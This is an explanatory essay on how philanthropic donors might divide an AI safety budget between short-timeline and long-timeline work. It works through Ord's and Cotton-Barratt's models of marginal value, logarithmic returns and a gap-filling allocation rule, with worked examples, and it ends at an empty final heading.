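# Splitting an AI safety budget between short-timeline and long-timeline work

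## The donor's decision

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, including the loss of human control over AI systems. Philanthropic donors fund part of this work, and they must choose projects without knowing when the most dangerous systems will arrive. Some projects help only if transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world on a civilisational scale, arrives within a few years, while others need a decade before they help much. A donor with a fixed sum must decide how much to give to each kind of project, and whether to give it now or later.

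More people may soon face that decision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026). In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation's head of AI safety grants writes that it is planning for an influx of philanthropic money, though the amount and timing are unclear.

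### What the money can buy

A donor with $10 million could fund near-term policy work, which tries to change what governments and AI companies do within months or a couple of years. The money would pay for lobbying, legal drafting and advocacy. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) recommends lobbying California's state government for a law or executive order that would sharply slow or pause AI development within 6 to 12 months. Near-term policy work also includes election spending. Hashim and Irwin reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) that political action committees that favour AI safety became a major source of money in the 2026 US midterm campaign. This work helps most if transformative AI comes soon. A law passed in 2027 can bind a company that builds it in 2028. By 2040 the leading companies, the technology and the politicians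 may all have changed, though a good law might still be in force.

The donor could instead pay for evaluations of current models, which test what an AI system can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it can help someone build a weapon or whether it deceives its supervisors. Jurkovic wants outside groups to measure how far AI companies have automated their own research, and to investigate incidents and misbehaviour from inside the companies. The results are relevant to decisions about the tested model and its near successors. They become outdated as companies replace their models, leaving mostly methods and experienced staff.

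Field-building is spending that increases the number and skill of people working on a problem. Academic field-building pays for institutes, posts and conferences that turn a topic into a discipline. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord did not know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, whom many governments want to consult. Building a field usually takes longer than paying for it. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Tsimerman still has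 to recruit the mathematicians, and they have to learn a new subject before they can contribute.

Training new researchers is field-building aimed at individuals, through doctoral scholarships, mentoring programmes and outreach to students. It does little if transformative AI arrives before the students finish. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor judge outreach to high-school and college students much less valuable if AI can do all AI research by 2027 than if it reaches that point in 2035 or 2045.

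Most near-term policy work and tests of current models are short-timeline work, which helps mostly if transformative AI arrives within a few years. Most academic field-building and researcher training is long-timeline work, which helps mostly if transformative AI arrives a decade or more from now. Much of the difference is due to lead time, the time between paying for work and its first useful effect. Durability also matters, since a test result that is useful next month can be worthless in three years.

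### Dates, odds and the next dollar

When people in the field speak carefully of their "AI timelines", they mean a probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. It assigns some probability to each year, and some to the far future or never. Ord argues that everyone's distribution should be broad because well-informed people continue to disagree. Ord's own distribution gives a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within 3 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 100.

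Planning around a single date is a bad idea, even if that date is in the middle of the distribution. *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post on Coefficient Giving's Substack, shows this with a choice between two careers. One person takes a junior policy job in January 2027. Another spends two years on a master's degree first and is 40% more effective in each year of work after that. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033 and only work done before then counts, the first person gets seven years of work. The graduate gets five years worth 1.4 each, which is also seven, so the two plans tie.

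If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2030, skipping the degree scores 4 and taking it scores 2.8, so the degree was a mistake. If it arrives at the end of 2036, the degree is the better choice, by 11.2 to 10. The decision therefore depends on the probability of each arrival year. With the distribution used in the post, the degree comes out slightly ahead, before accounting for work mattering more at some dates than at others. A donor deciding whether to pay for the scholarship faces the same calculation as the student.

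Donors also have to consider what others are funding, because that affects marginal value, the extra good done by the next dollar. Marginal value tends to fall as spending rises, a pattern called diminishing returns. For example, once the most experienced testers are funded, the next million dollars for evaluations may go to a team that is still learning the work. This is one of the main reasons to divide a large budget. If the last dollar did as much good as the first, the donor could give everything to the best project.

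The most likely arrival date is not necessarily the one where a dollar does the most good. Leverage is how much good a given effort does in a scenario if that scenario happens, and it can differ a great deal between an early arrival and a late one. For example, if one scenario has a 10% chance and a leverage of 5, and another has a 40% chance and a leverage of 1, multiplying chance by leverage gives 0.5 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so the less likely scenario deserves more attention. MacAskill and Taylor treat probability and leverage separately for this reason. Much of the disagreement among people who advise donors is about leverage.

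Two further considerations affect when a donor should fund work for long timelines. Nearsightedness, the loss in value from working on a problem before its shape is clear, is a reason to wait. A researcher who tries in 2026 to make the AI of 2045 safe does not know how engineers will build it, and may solve the wrong problem. Serial work is a reason to start now, because its stages must follow one another and more money later cannot replace an early start. A doctoral student has to become a supervisor before training students of their own, and ten times the budget in 2035 will not produce in one year a professor whose training needed to start in 2026.

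### Bet, split or wait

The donor has three choices. The simplest is to bet on one date and fund only work that helps if that date is right. This lets the donor become expert in one kind of grant, but nearly all the benefit is lost if the date is wrong. Ord warns officials against picking whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not.

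A second choice is to split the money between short-timeline and long-timeline work. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggests a portfolio of separate efforts aimed at early and late scenarios rather than one strategy for both. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective giving, takes much the same view of catastrophic risks in general. Part of a split budget will look badly placed in hindsight, but the donor accepts that in advance to have something useful ready in either scenario.

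The third choice is to hold the money back, invest it, and spend it once the date is clearer. The sum may grow, and better projects may turn up. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Taylor also discuss the value of spending philanthropic money on AI labour during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. A donor who expected that to be the best use of the money would want a large reserve.

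A donor who doesn't know the date can hold money back in the hope of learning it, or split the money now to cover several possible dates. The choice depends partly on whether the donor will learn the date in time to act on it. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the uncertainty will clear until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will remain. Even if the donor did learn the date in time, some things would still take time to set up. Coefficient Giving says that organisations need calendar time to hire and plan, and concludes that resources they receive today are worth more than resources that arrive in two years.

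A donor who holds everything back is also largely betting that transformative AI will arrive late, because any money still in the bank when it arrives will have paid for no laws, tests or researchers. Waiting carries a financial risk too. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several of the field's large funders have wealth closely tied to AI companies, and asks how a crash in those companies' value would affect the money available.

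Serial long-timeline work can't be put off without losing time that later funding won't restore. MacAskill and Taylor make the same objection, that donors can't defer all long-timeline work without losing something. Some donors will still be drawn to funding short-timeline work now and leaving long-timeline work until it is clear that transformative AI did not come early. This has some logic, since money for the early scenario is useless after the date has passed. Donors can also mix the choices in other ways, for example by splitting most of the budget now and keeping a reserve.

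### What "short" and "long" refer to

Advice on this question goes back more than a decade, and the meanings of its terms have changed. Cotton-Barratt used "soon" for human-level AI within 20 years of 2015 and "later" for the five decades after that, but called the cut-off somewhat arbitrary. MacAskill and Taylor, writing in January 2026, used "short" for fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2027, "medium" for 2035 and "long" for 2045. The end of 2045 was then just under 20 years away, so even their "long" scenario would have fit within the 20-year span that Cotton-Barratt called "soon".

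Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, describes the same shift. A decade ago, people argued over whether human-level AI was more than a century away or might come in as little as 20 years. Now even people relatively sceptical of the danger often expect it in five or ten years. By November 2026, Jurkovic was writing of a one-year timeline. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many others revising their timelines that month, after the evaluation group METR reported how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

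The shift changes which projects fall under each label. A five-year doctorate that began in 2015 would have finished 15 years before the end of Cotton-Barratt's early period, but one that begins in 2026 finishes about three years after the end of MacAskill and Taylor's short scenario. A donor comparing advice from different authors is safer converting every "short" and "long" into calendar years first.

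The event at the end of the timeline also differs from author to author.

| Threshold | What has to happen | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | AI reaches roughly human ability across the board | Cotton-Barratt |
| Fully automated AI research and development | AI does all the work of producing better AI | MacAskill and Taylor |
| Transformative AI | AI brings civilisational change, for example by doubling the global rate of technological progress | Ord |

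Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, also forecast a narrower threshold, the "Automated Coder", which is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A company could pass that point well before anything happened on a civilisational scale. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI risk expect human-level AI very soon and a transformed world only much later. A donor who asks such people for their timeline could get a short or a long one, depending on which threshold they have in mind.

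Which threshold matters depends on the grant. A programme that trains researchers may lose much of its value once AI can do the research, whereas a law on how companies deploy AI could keep working after that. *Timelines to what?* proposes setting capability thresholds aside and asking when people will make the most important decisions about AI. Those decisions may be spread over years before and after any technical milestone.

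Some grants are useful whether transformative AI arrives early or late. MacAskill and Taylor point out that research aimed at an early arrival also builds a community of researchers, who can turn to other problems if the arrival is late. Policy grants vary in how soon they can have an effect. Lobbying for an executive order is about the most short-term work a philanthropist can fund, while supporting a candidate for state office is more useful if there is time for that person to rise to a more powerful office. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe, and its call for proposals covers both using the bargaining power these countries have now and growing the field. Coefficient Giving is speeding up its grants because transformative AI may be close, but it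 considers most of its AI work worth doing even if it is not.

Most grants fall somewhere between purely short-timeline and purely long-timeline work. A donor who pays for a team of model testers in 2026 can expect results in 2027. If transformative AI does not arrive until 2037, the same grant may also have trained some of the people who are senior researchers in the field by then.

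## Models of which timeline the next dollar should serve

An old piece of advice in AI safety is to build skills, supporters and money first, and to leave most direct research until the danger is closer. Ord set out the reasons in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). A year later Cotton-Barratt replied that AI might arrive early, when only today's researchers and donors could help. He built two simple models to weigh that possibility against the greater likelihood of a late arrival.

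### Building capacity first

Ord argues for delay because of nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing far in advance which work will be useful. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe might later find that AI was not the biggest risk, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later.

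Some work, however, loses value if it is delayed. Course-setting, which means finding out which direction a field should take and moving it there, helps more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement means making lasting gains in skill, influence or efficiency, for example by getting a degree, and someone who makes them early has more years to use them. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested at a few percent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can increase labour faster than that for a while, and Ord guessed that an hour of early recruitment could produce a hundred hours of later work. He warned that growing too fast can change a movement's values or cause it to collapse.

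Nearsightedness also affects money, political influence and committed supporters less than it affects research, because people can redirect them when the problem becomes clearer. Ord thought using labour for growth or course-setting could plausibly produce ten times as much value.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, his term for what makes serial work hard to speed up. The business examples he knew suggested that it would justify starting a couple of years early at most, not decades.

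Ord concluded that the field should spend about a decade mostly on course-setting, self-improvement and growth, and then shift towards direct research. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, earns the subject academic respect or keeps supporters interested. The schedule relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading AI researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. Ord's decade of capacity-building ended in 2024. In 2026 the EA Forum promoted its copy of the paper, which the Global Priorities Project had first published, with a reader poll on how the field had used the time.

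### Help that only present donors can give

Cotton-Barratt accepted most of this but thought that uncertainty about the date strengthened the case for direct work. People who are now children will be able to work on the problem if AI arrives in 2050, but if it arrives in 2029, all the help has to come from people and donors active in the next three years or so. Today's donors supply a larger share of the total effort if AI arrives early. With diminishing returns, for example, $10 million does more good as 5% of a $200 million effort than as 0.5% of a $2 billion effort.

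The argument works best for direct research that somebody else could do just as well in 2040 if AI had not arrived by then. It is weaker against serial work for the late scenario, which also depends on present donors. And if three years is too short for any project to work, a donor may be the only person able to help and still have nothing useful to fund.

Cotton-Barratt also thought that people would probably neglect the early scenario without a deliberate correction. Close and concrete dangers attract attention, but he thought the fear of looking foolish probably had a stronger effect. Someone who works on a scenario with a 1% chance will probably see it fail to happen, and the estimate may then look like a silly exaggeration. He also worried that people could take a large effort aimed at early AI as a promise that AI was near, which would damage the field's credibility if AI came late.

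### From unknown difficulty to diminishing returns

Both models depend on an assumption about how effort turns into success. In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt supposes that people solve a problem as soon as they have put in some fixed but unknown amount of resources. In the hardest cases, even the order of magnitude is unknown, which Cotton-Barratt takes to mean roughly that no tenfold range, such as $10 million to $100 million, has more than a 30% chance of containing the amount.

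With so little to go on, he treats every tenfold range between a lowest plausible amount, a, and a highest plausible amount, b, as equally likely. If everyone together spends x, the chance of success is

log(x/a) / log(b/a)

The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of total effort, so each doubling adds the same amount. Suppose that making AI safe costs between $1 million and $10 billion, with a 25% chance that the cost falls in each of the four tenfold ranges in that span. Every doubling of total spending then adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success.

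The value of the next unit is the slope of this curve, which is proportional to 1/x. In the example, an extra $1 million adds about 1 percentage point if everyone else spends $10 million, but only about 0.1 points if everyone else spends $100 million. The relevant total is everything people will have spent by the time they need the solution, including money that other donors have not given yet.

### The direct-work model

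The first model compares a little extra direct work on two problems. S is the problem of making AI safe if it arrives soon, and L is the same problem if it arrives later. Cotton-Barratt assumes that a donor's work has no effect on how much work other people do. The value of an extra unit of work on S, written v(S), is then the probability of facing S multiplied by the chance that the extra unit solves it:

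v(S) = p(S) × n(S) / r(S)

Here p(S) is the probability that AI arrives soon. The total relevant effort that S will receive before its deadline is r(S), which goes underneath because of the 1/x rule. The last term, n(S), adjusts for nearsightedness by measuring how useful work done today is compared with work done when AI is nearly here. Writing the same equation for L and dividing one by the other gives

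v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

A result above 1 means the next dollar does more good in the early scenario. The effort ratio is inverted relative to the other two because each extra dollar does less good on a problem that receives more effort.

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate each ratio. Eight estimated the probability ratio after a discussion. The other ratios had five estimates each, made without a discussion. The last row of the table is for the growth model, which also depends on the amount of past work, h.

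| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Chance of AI arriving soon and later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Usefulness of today's work for each problem | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total effort on each problem by its deadline | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Effort each problem had already received | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra dollar of direct work on the early problem was worth about three times as much as one on the late problem, even though the typical respondent thought early arrival less than a quarter as likely as late arrival. This ratio applies to the next dollar and doesn't translate directly into budget shares, because the early problem's advantage shrinks as money moves to it.

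Cotton-Barratt points out that the calculation should use the expected value of 1/r, where r is the effort ratio, rather than the expected value of r. Suppose the late problem is equally likely to receive 5 or 50 times as much effort as the early one. The average ratio is 27.5, but the formula should use about 9, because an extra dollar does the most good when total effort is low.

The full model also includes a term for the range of each problem's possible difficulty. Cotton-Barratt left it out of the simple version because it makes little difference. Even if one problem's difficulty spans six orders of magnitude and the other's spans three, the result changes by only a factor of two.

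### The growth model

The direct-work model leaves out Ord's point that work today can attract more work tomorrow. Cotton-Barratt's other model goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that effort on each problem grows exponentially from the effort so far until the deadline. If a donor raises the total work done on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher from then on.

With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same chance of success whether the total is large or small, so the date of the deadline drops out. The remaining question is how large a percentage the donor's dollar adds. If donors have so far spent $1 million on the early problem and $3 million on the late one, another $10,000 adds 1% to the first total and a third of 1% to the second. The formula becomes

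v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

and the medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. The late problem is now the better choice, by a factor of about 1.5. Nearsightedness no longer appears, since this model values a dollar for the later work it brings in.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two results. He concluded that neither scenario was worth several orders of magnitude more than the other, so an unusually good project for one would often beat an ordinary project for the other. He also concluded that work on the late scenario is useful mainly for attracting more people and attention, and should be planned with that in mind. He saw only weak support for shifting effort towards the early scenario.

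Donors often face a comparison that neither model makes, between direct work for an early arrival, such as testing current models, and field-building for a late one. Combining the two sets of assumptions gives

p(S)/p(L) × n(S) × h(L)/r(S)

If the early problem eventually receives ten times the effort it had received by 2015, h(L)/r(S) is 3/10. Even if today's work on the early problem loses nothing to nearsightedness, the result is 0.22 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.066, which makes late field-building about 15 times better. This advantage depends on decades of uninterrupted growth.

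### How little the estimates settle

Estimates varied widely around the medians. In the direct-work model, the lowest answers multiply to 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.12, which would make the late problem eight times better to work on. The highest multiply to 1.7 × 3 × 30 = 153 in favour of the early one. In the growth model, the result ranges from 0.17 to 17. These extremes combine answers that may have come from different people, so perhaps nobody held either view in full. Still, Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could turn a definite preference for early work into a definite preference for late work.

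In the direct-work model, only the effort ratio can reverse the result by itself. With the other inputs at their medians, the lowest estimate of the effort ratio, 1.4, gives 0.46, while the lowest probability ratio gives 2.6 and the lowest nearsightedness ratio gives 1.1. A donor using this model should therefore think hardest about how much other people will spend before a late arrival.

The respondents were also few, and they all worked at one institute. The eight who estimated the probability ratio had just discussed it with one another, so their answers were not independent.

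### Putting in current numbers

The probability ratio is the easiest input to replace. One source is the expert survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which asked about AI that outperforms strong professionals at most non-physical work. Counted from 2026, Cotton-Barratt's two periods are 2026 to 2046 and 2046 to 2096. Spreading probability evenly between the survey's reported dates gives a ratio of about 0.73, more than three times the 2015 figure.

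With the other inputs unchanged, the direct-work model now gives 0.73 × 1.5 × 10 = 11, and the growth model gives 0.73 × 3 = 2.2. Both results favour the early problem, but the unchanged inputs are as old as the one that was replaced.

The amount of past work has grown enormously. In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar put the field's spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. Coefficient Giving's initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute is more than the whole field spent in 2016. Two organisations did almost all the work in 2014. One concentrated on broad strategy, and the other paid little attention to deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems.

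Much of the newer work, including every test of today's language models, is mainly relevant to an early arrival. If the early problem has now received as much work as the late one, the late-to-early ratio of past work is 1 instead of 3, and the growth model gives 0.73, which favours the late problem again. The break-even ratio is about 1.4. A donor who updates the probability but not the ratio of past work could therefore get the wrong answer.

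Nearsightedness has probably changed too. Researchers can now study systems that may closely resemble the AI of 2028, which nobody could do in 2015. The AI of 2045 may still be very different, yet a 20-year definition of "soon" covers both dates. A donor in 2026 needs a narrower definition, which changes every input. Someone who assigns a 10% chance to the next five years and 60% to dates more than a decade away has a probability ratio of 0.17, lower than the 2015 median.

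A narrower definition also raises the effort ratio, because little time remains before an early deadline. In a research note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community, which has supported much AI safety work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If AI safety work grew at those rates from the start of 2026, the total done by the end of 2035 would be 8 to 15 times the total done by the end of 2027. By the end of 2045, it would be 27 to 152 times the 2027 total. Including work from before 2026 would reduce these ratios, while new government spending on the late problem would raise them.

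MacAskill and Taylor think that if advanced AI arrives late, there is more likely to be a period in which people can hire controlled, human-level AI researchers in large numbers. These AI researchers would then add so much work on the late problem that ordinary research done on it today would be a tiny part of the total.

Neither formula has a separate term for lead time. A grant made in December 2026 to a team that needs a year to hire staff will do almost nothing about AI that arrives at the end of 2027, however large the effort ratio is. The donor has to lower the estimated value of such a grant separately.

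### Testing the assumptions

Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that the models' results depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If success instead rises with the square root of total effort, the value of the next unit is proportional to 1/√x, so a tenfold difference in effort changes that value by a factor of only 3.16. With the 2015 medians, the direct-work model then gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.16 = 1.04, almost exactly a tie. If returns did not diminish at all, the result would be 0.33, and the next unit would be worth three times as much on the late problem.

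The logarithmic rule has some theoretical support. In an essay on fields of research, Cotton-Barratt shows that the rule should roughly hold when a field contains many problems, their difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude, and harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones. He also built a spreadsheet model of a field with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, all worked on in parallel. Under the logarithmic rule, the value of an extra unit of effort should fall by a factor of 2 when total effort goes from 1,000 to 2,000 units. In the model it fell by a factor of only 1.4, but with 200 problems it fell by a factor of 1.9.

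The gap arises because the smaller field is running out of problems. Cotton-Barratt doubted that this happens often, since real fields tend to find new questions as they grow. He was more cautious about applying the rule at the beginning and end of a field, where it can break down. AI safety was near its beginning in 2015, with annual spending of a few million dollars.

A known minimum difficulty would be a bigger problem for short-timeline work. If making AI safe takes at least 1,000 researcher-years, and the field can complete only 500 on a short timeline, then one more researcher-year adds nothing. The logarithmic rule would wrongly give that year a high value because total effort is so low. The minimum matters less for work that can partly succeed, such as a law that slows development without solving the technical problem.

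The models also treat money and labour as interchangeable. MacAskill and Taylor expect a shortage of talent, rather than money, if AI arrives by the end of 2027, because new projects and researchers take time to get going. An experienced researcher's work on an early scenario with few researchers may be very valuable, but a donor's extra million may not bring in another such researcher in time.

Cotton-Barratt assumed that work on the two problems is independent, called this unrealistic, and did not know which way the error went. The assumption may undervalue early work because, as MacAskill and Taylor point out, the researchers can move on to other problems. In the growth model with the 2015 medians, a dollar spent on the early problem is worth $0.66 spent on the late one. If more than about a third of its effect carried over to the late problem, the early dollar would be the better choice.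 Work on the late problem sometimes helps with the early one too, as when a new university institute produces a useful result within two years, and this would raise the carry-over required.

Endless growth is the least realistic assumption, and it favours the late problem. Ord expected recruitment to level off once a movement had reached the people easiest to interest. If a field that grows by 20% a year receives a 1% boost today, it reaches any given size about 20 days sooner. If growth then stops for 20 years, the boost adds about 0.2% to all the work done by the end of that period, instead of the 1% in Cotton-Barratt's model.

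That cuts the value of a dollar for the late problem to about a fifth. If the early deadline falls before growth stops, the growth model's original ratio rises from 0.66 to about 3 in favour of the early problem. The advantage of late field-building over early direct work falls from about 15 to 1 with endless growth to about 3 to 1.

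## From the value of the next dollar to shares of a budget

Cotton-Barratt's models compare one extra dollar on each side. To turn that comparison into a budget, a donor with $200 million can imagine paying it out $1 million at a time, always to the side where the next million does more expected good. Because of diminishing returns, that side's advantage shrinks as it receives more money. If the next million would do equal expected good on both sides before the money runs out, the donor divides the rest to keep the two equal.

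A budget is therefore well split when the last dollar on each side does equal expected good. If the last dollar spent on short-timeline work did more, the donor could improve the result by moving a dollar there from long-timeline work. A donor whose money runs out before the two sides become equal should give everything to the side where each dollar does more expected good.

### Filling the gap

With the logarithmic returns of Cotton-Barratt's models, this becomes a simple rule. Suppose that AI arrives either early or late and that success is worth the same in both cases. Suppose also that the two problems are equally tractable, meaning that each doubling of total spending adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of success. The expected good is then proportional to

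p(S) × log T(S) + p(L) × log T(L)

Here p(S) and p(L) are the probabilities of an early and a late arrival. T(S) is everything that the donor and everyone else will have spent on short-timeline work by the early deadline, and T(L) is the matching total for long-timeline work. An extra dollar is worth p(S)/T(S) on the short side and p(L)/T(L) on the long side. These are equal when

T(S)/T(L) = p(S)/p(L)

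Total spending on each scenario should therefore be proportional to its probability. If an early arrival has a 40% chance, 40% of all the money should go to short-timeline work. Because that share applies to everyone's combined spending, a donor should work out the right totals, subtract what other people are spending, and fill the gap, rather than divide a personal budget 40/60.

Suppose an early arrival has a 40% chance and a late one 60%, and other people are spending $300 million on short-timeline work and $900 million on long-timeline work. A donor with $200 million brings the total to $1.4 billion, and 40% of that is $560 million. Short-timeline work is $260 million below that figure, which is more than the donor has, so the whole $200 million goes there. Even the last dollar does 1.2 times as much good there as it would in long-timeline work.

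A donor with $1 billion brings the total to $2.2 billion. The right totals are now $880 million for short-timeline work and $1.32 billion for long-timeline work, so the donor gives $580 million to the former and $420 million to the latter.

If the chance of an early arrival is only 20%, short-timeline work should get $280 million of the $1.4 billion. Other people already spend more than that on it, so the $200 million donor now gives everything to long-timeline work. The $1 billion donor still splits, giving $140 million to short-timeline work and $860 million to long-timeline work.

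A quick way to choose a side for the next dollar is to divide what other people spend on each side by that side's probability and pick the side with the lower figure. If short timelines have a 40% probability, others spend $7.5 million per percentage point on the short side and $15 million on the long side, so the next dollar should go to the short side. At 20%, the figures are $15 million and $11.25 million, so it should go to the long side.

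Engineers solve much the same problem when they divide a transmitter's power among several channels. Xie's *Lecture 19* introduces it with a Christmas shopper who has a fixed budget and wants many gifts but also some variety. The solution is called "water-filling" because it resembles pouring water into a tank with an uneven floor. Water collects in the deepest part first and reaches the higher parts only if there is enough. *Water Filling in Communications*, by Gowers, Al-Izzi and colleagues, uses a computer to solve a version in which each channel starts with a fixed amount, which plays the same role as other people's spending.

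If the two scenarios differ in tractability or importance, a donor can multiply each probability by a weight that reflects the difference. Suppose success is worth twice as much if AI arrives early. At a 40% chance of early arrival, the weighted figures are 0.8 for early and 0.6 for late. The $1 billion donor's split then moves from $580 million for short-timeline work and $420 million for long-timeline work to $957 million and $43 million.

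However, small errors in a large donor's split do little harm. In the original example, an even split of the $1 billion achieves more than 99% of the good that the best split does. Giving it all to short-timeline work achieves 11% less than the best split, and giving it all to long-timeline work achieves 32% less.

### Small gifts and large ones

The donor's size determines how often splitting is right. The table keeps other people's spending at $300 million and $900 million.

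| Donor's budget | If early arrival has a 40% chance | If early arrival has a 20% chance | Chances of early arrival at which the donor should split |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | All short | All long | 24.8% to 25.6% |
| $200 million | All short | All long | 21% to 36% |
| $1 billion | $580 million short, $420 million long | $140 million short, $860 million long | 14% to 59% |

In this model, the range in the last column is as wide as the donor's share of all spending. The $200 million donor provides 14% of the total, so it should split its budget if the chance of early arrival falls within a range 14 percentage points wide. For the $10 million donor, the range is less than one point wide. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely, so a small donor may be unsure which side to fund but can be fairly sure that funding only one is better than splitting.

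*Giving your all* (Landsburg, 1997) argues for concentrating gifts on one charity when they are small relative to the cause. Someone who plans to give to the aid charity CARE would not switch to the American Cancer Society on hearing that a stranger had just given to CARE. The donor's own first gift changes CARE's needs no more than the stranger's did, so the donor has no more reason to send the next gift elsewhere. Landsburg suspects that people often diversify because giving feels good.

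*The one charity theorem* reaches the same conclusion by assuming that, when a gift is small enough, each dollar to a given charity does as much good as the one before. The best plan is then to give every dollar to the charity where it does the most good. The argument fails for charities so small that the gift uses up their best opportunities, but it may still hold for whole classes of charities. A $10 million donor might therefore fund five small organisations that test AI models, because none of them could use the whole sum well, and still give nothing to long-timeline work.

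Large budgets, unlike a household's $5,000 donation, can lower the returns on the work they fund. Ord told Robert Wiblin in an interview that governments should hedge against early AI while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years. That is sensible for a government, which can fund the best short-timeline work until another dollar there does no more good than a dollar spent on long-timeline work.

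### Why a small donor might still split

Some donors are risk-averse and want to be sure of having some effect. In the 40% example, a donor who gives $10 million to short-timeline work has a 60% chance of preparing for the wrong scenario. An even split helps whichever date is right, but it reduces the expected good by about a quarter. Tomasik (2013) thinks people carry this caution over from their private finances, where it makes sense because meeting basic needs matters more than a long-shot bet on a second mansion. Splitting mostly protects the donor from having personally achieved nothing. Other people are already spending $900 million on long-timeline work, so the world would not be unprepared for a late arrival just because this donor had funded short-timeline work.

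Doubt about the estimates is a weaker reason to split the budget than it seems. A donor who thinks the chance of early arrival is equally likely to be 20% or 40% should use 30%, and at 30% short-timeline work is still the better choice in the example. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* compares this to choosing between a lottery ticket with a 60% chance of winning and one with a 50% chance. The 60% ticket may lose, but that is no reason to spend some of the money on the other.

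Doubt matters more when a gift can reduce it. A donor who funds a small project on the side they favour less may learn whether its staff are competent and could use more money. Tomasik gives this as one reason to spread gifts among small start-up charities, but advises donors to large charities to concentrate theirs. This information is useful only if the donor will have more to give later or can share it with someone who will.

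The organisations may also fail. *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* (2014), an exchange between two bloggers, includes the argument that if everyone gives to one charity and crooks run it, all the money is lost. This is a good reason for donors as a group to support several charities. Giving What We Can answers that each donor should count how much a charity adds to overall variety when judging it, and then give everything to the best one. The gap-filling rule already does part of this, because it gives extra value to whichever side has too little money for its probability.

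Coordination is a stronger reason to split. Suppose 100 donors with $10 million each follow the rule at the same time, without knowing about one another. If the chance of early arrival is 40%, they all choose the short side and raise its total to $1.3 billion. The next dollar would then do more than twice as much good on the long side. If the donors can talk, 58 of them can fund the short side and 42 the long side, which produces the same totals as the single $1 billion donor. If they can't, they can reach the same totals by each splitting their money 58/42.

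A small donor's choice of side can also make no difference. Suppose the $1 billion donor waits to see what everyone else gives and then fills the gaps. If a small donor has given $10 million to the short side, the large donor gives $574 million there instead of $580 million and moves the other $6 million to the long side. The small gift therefore adds a net $4 million to the short side and $6 million to the long side. The result would be the same if the small donor had given to the long side.

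A small donor in that position can add more by paying for things that the large donor can't or won't fund. *we need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 post by someone who works on AI safety policy and field-building, gives examples including METR, an evaluation group that cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation, and US political campaigns, which can accept only $7,000 from each donor. The post also argues that small donors are better placed to start a wide range of new projects, some of which larger funders will later expand.

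### Planning a career around one date

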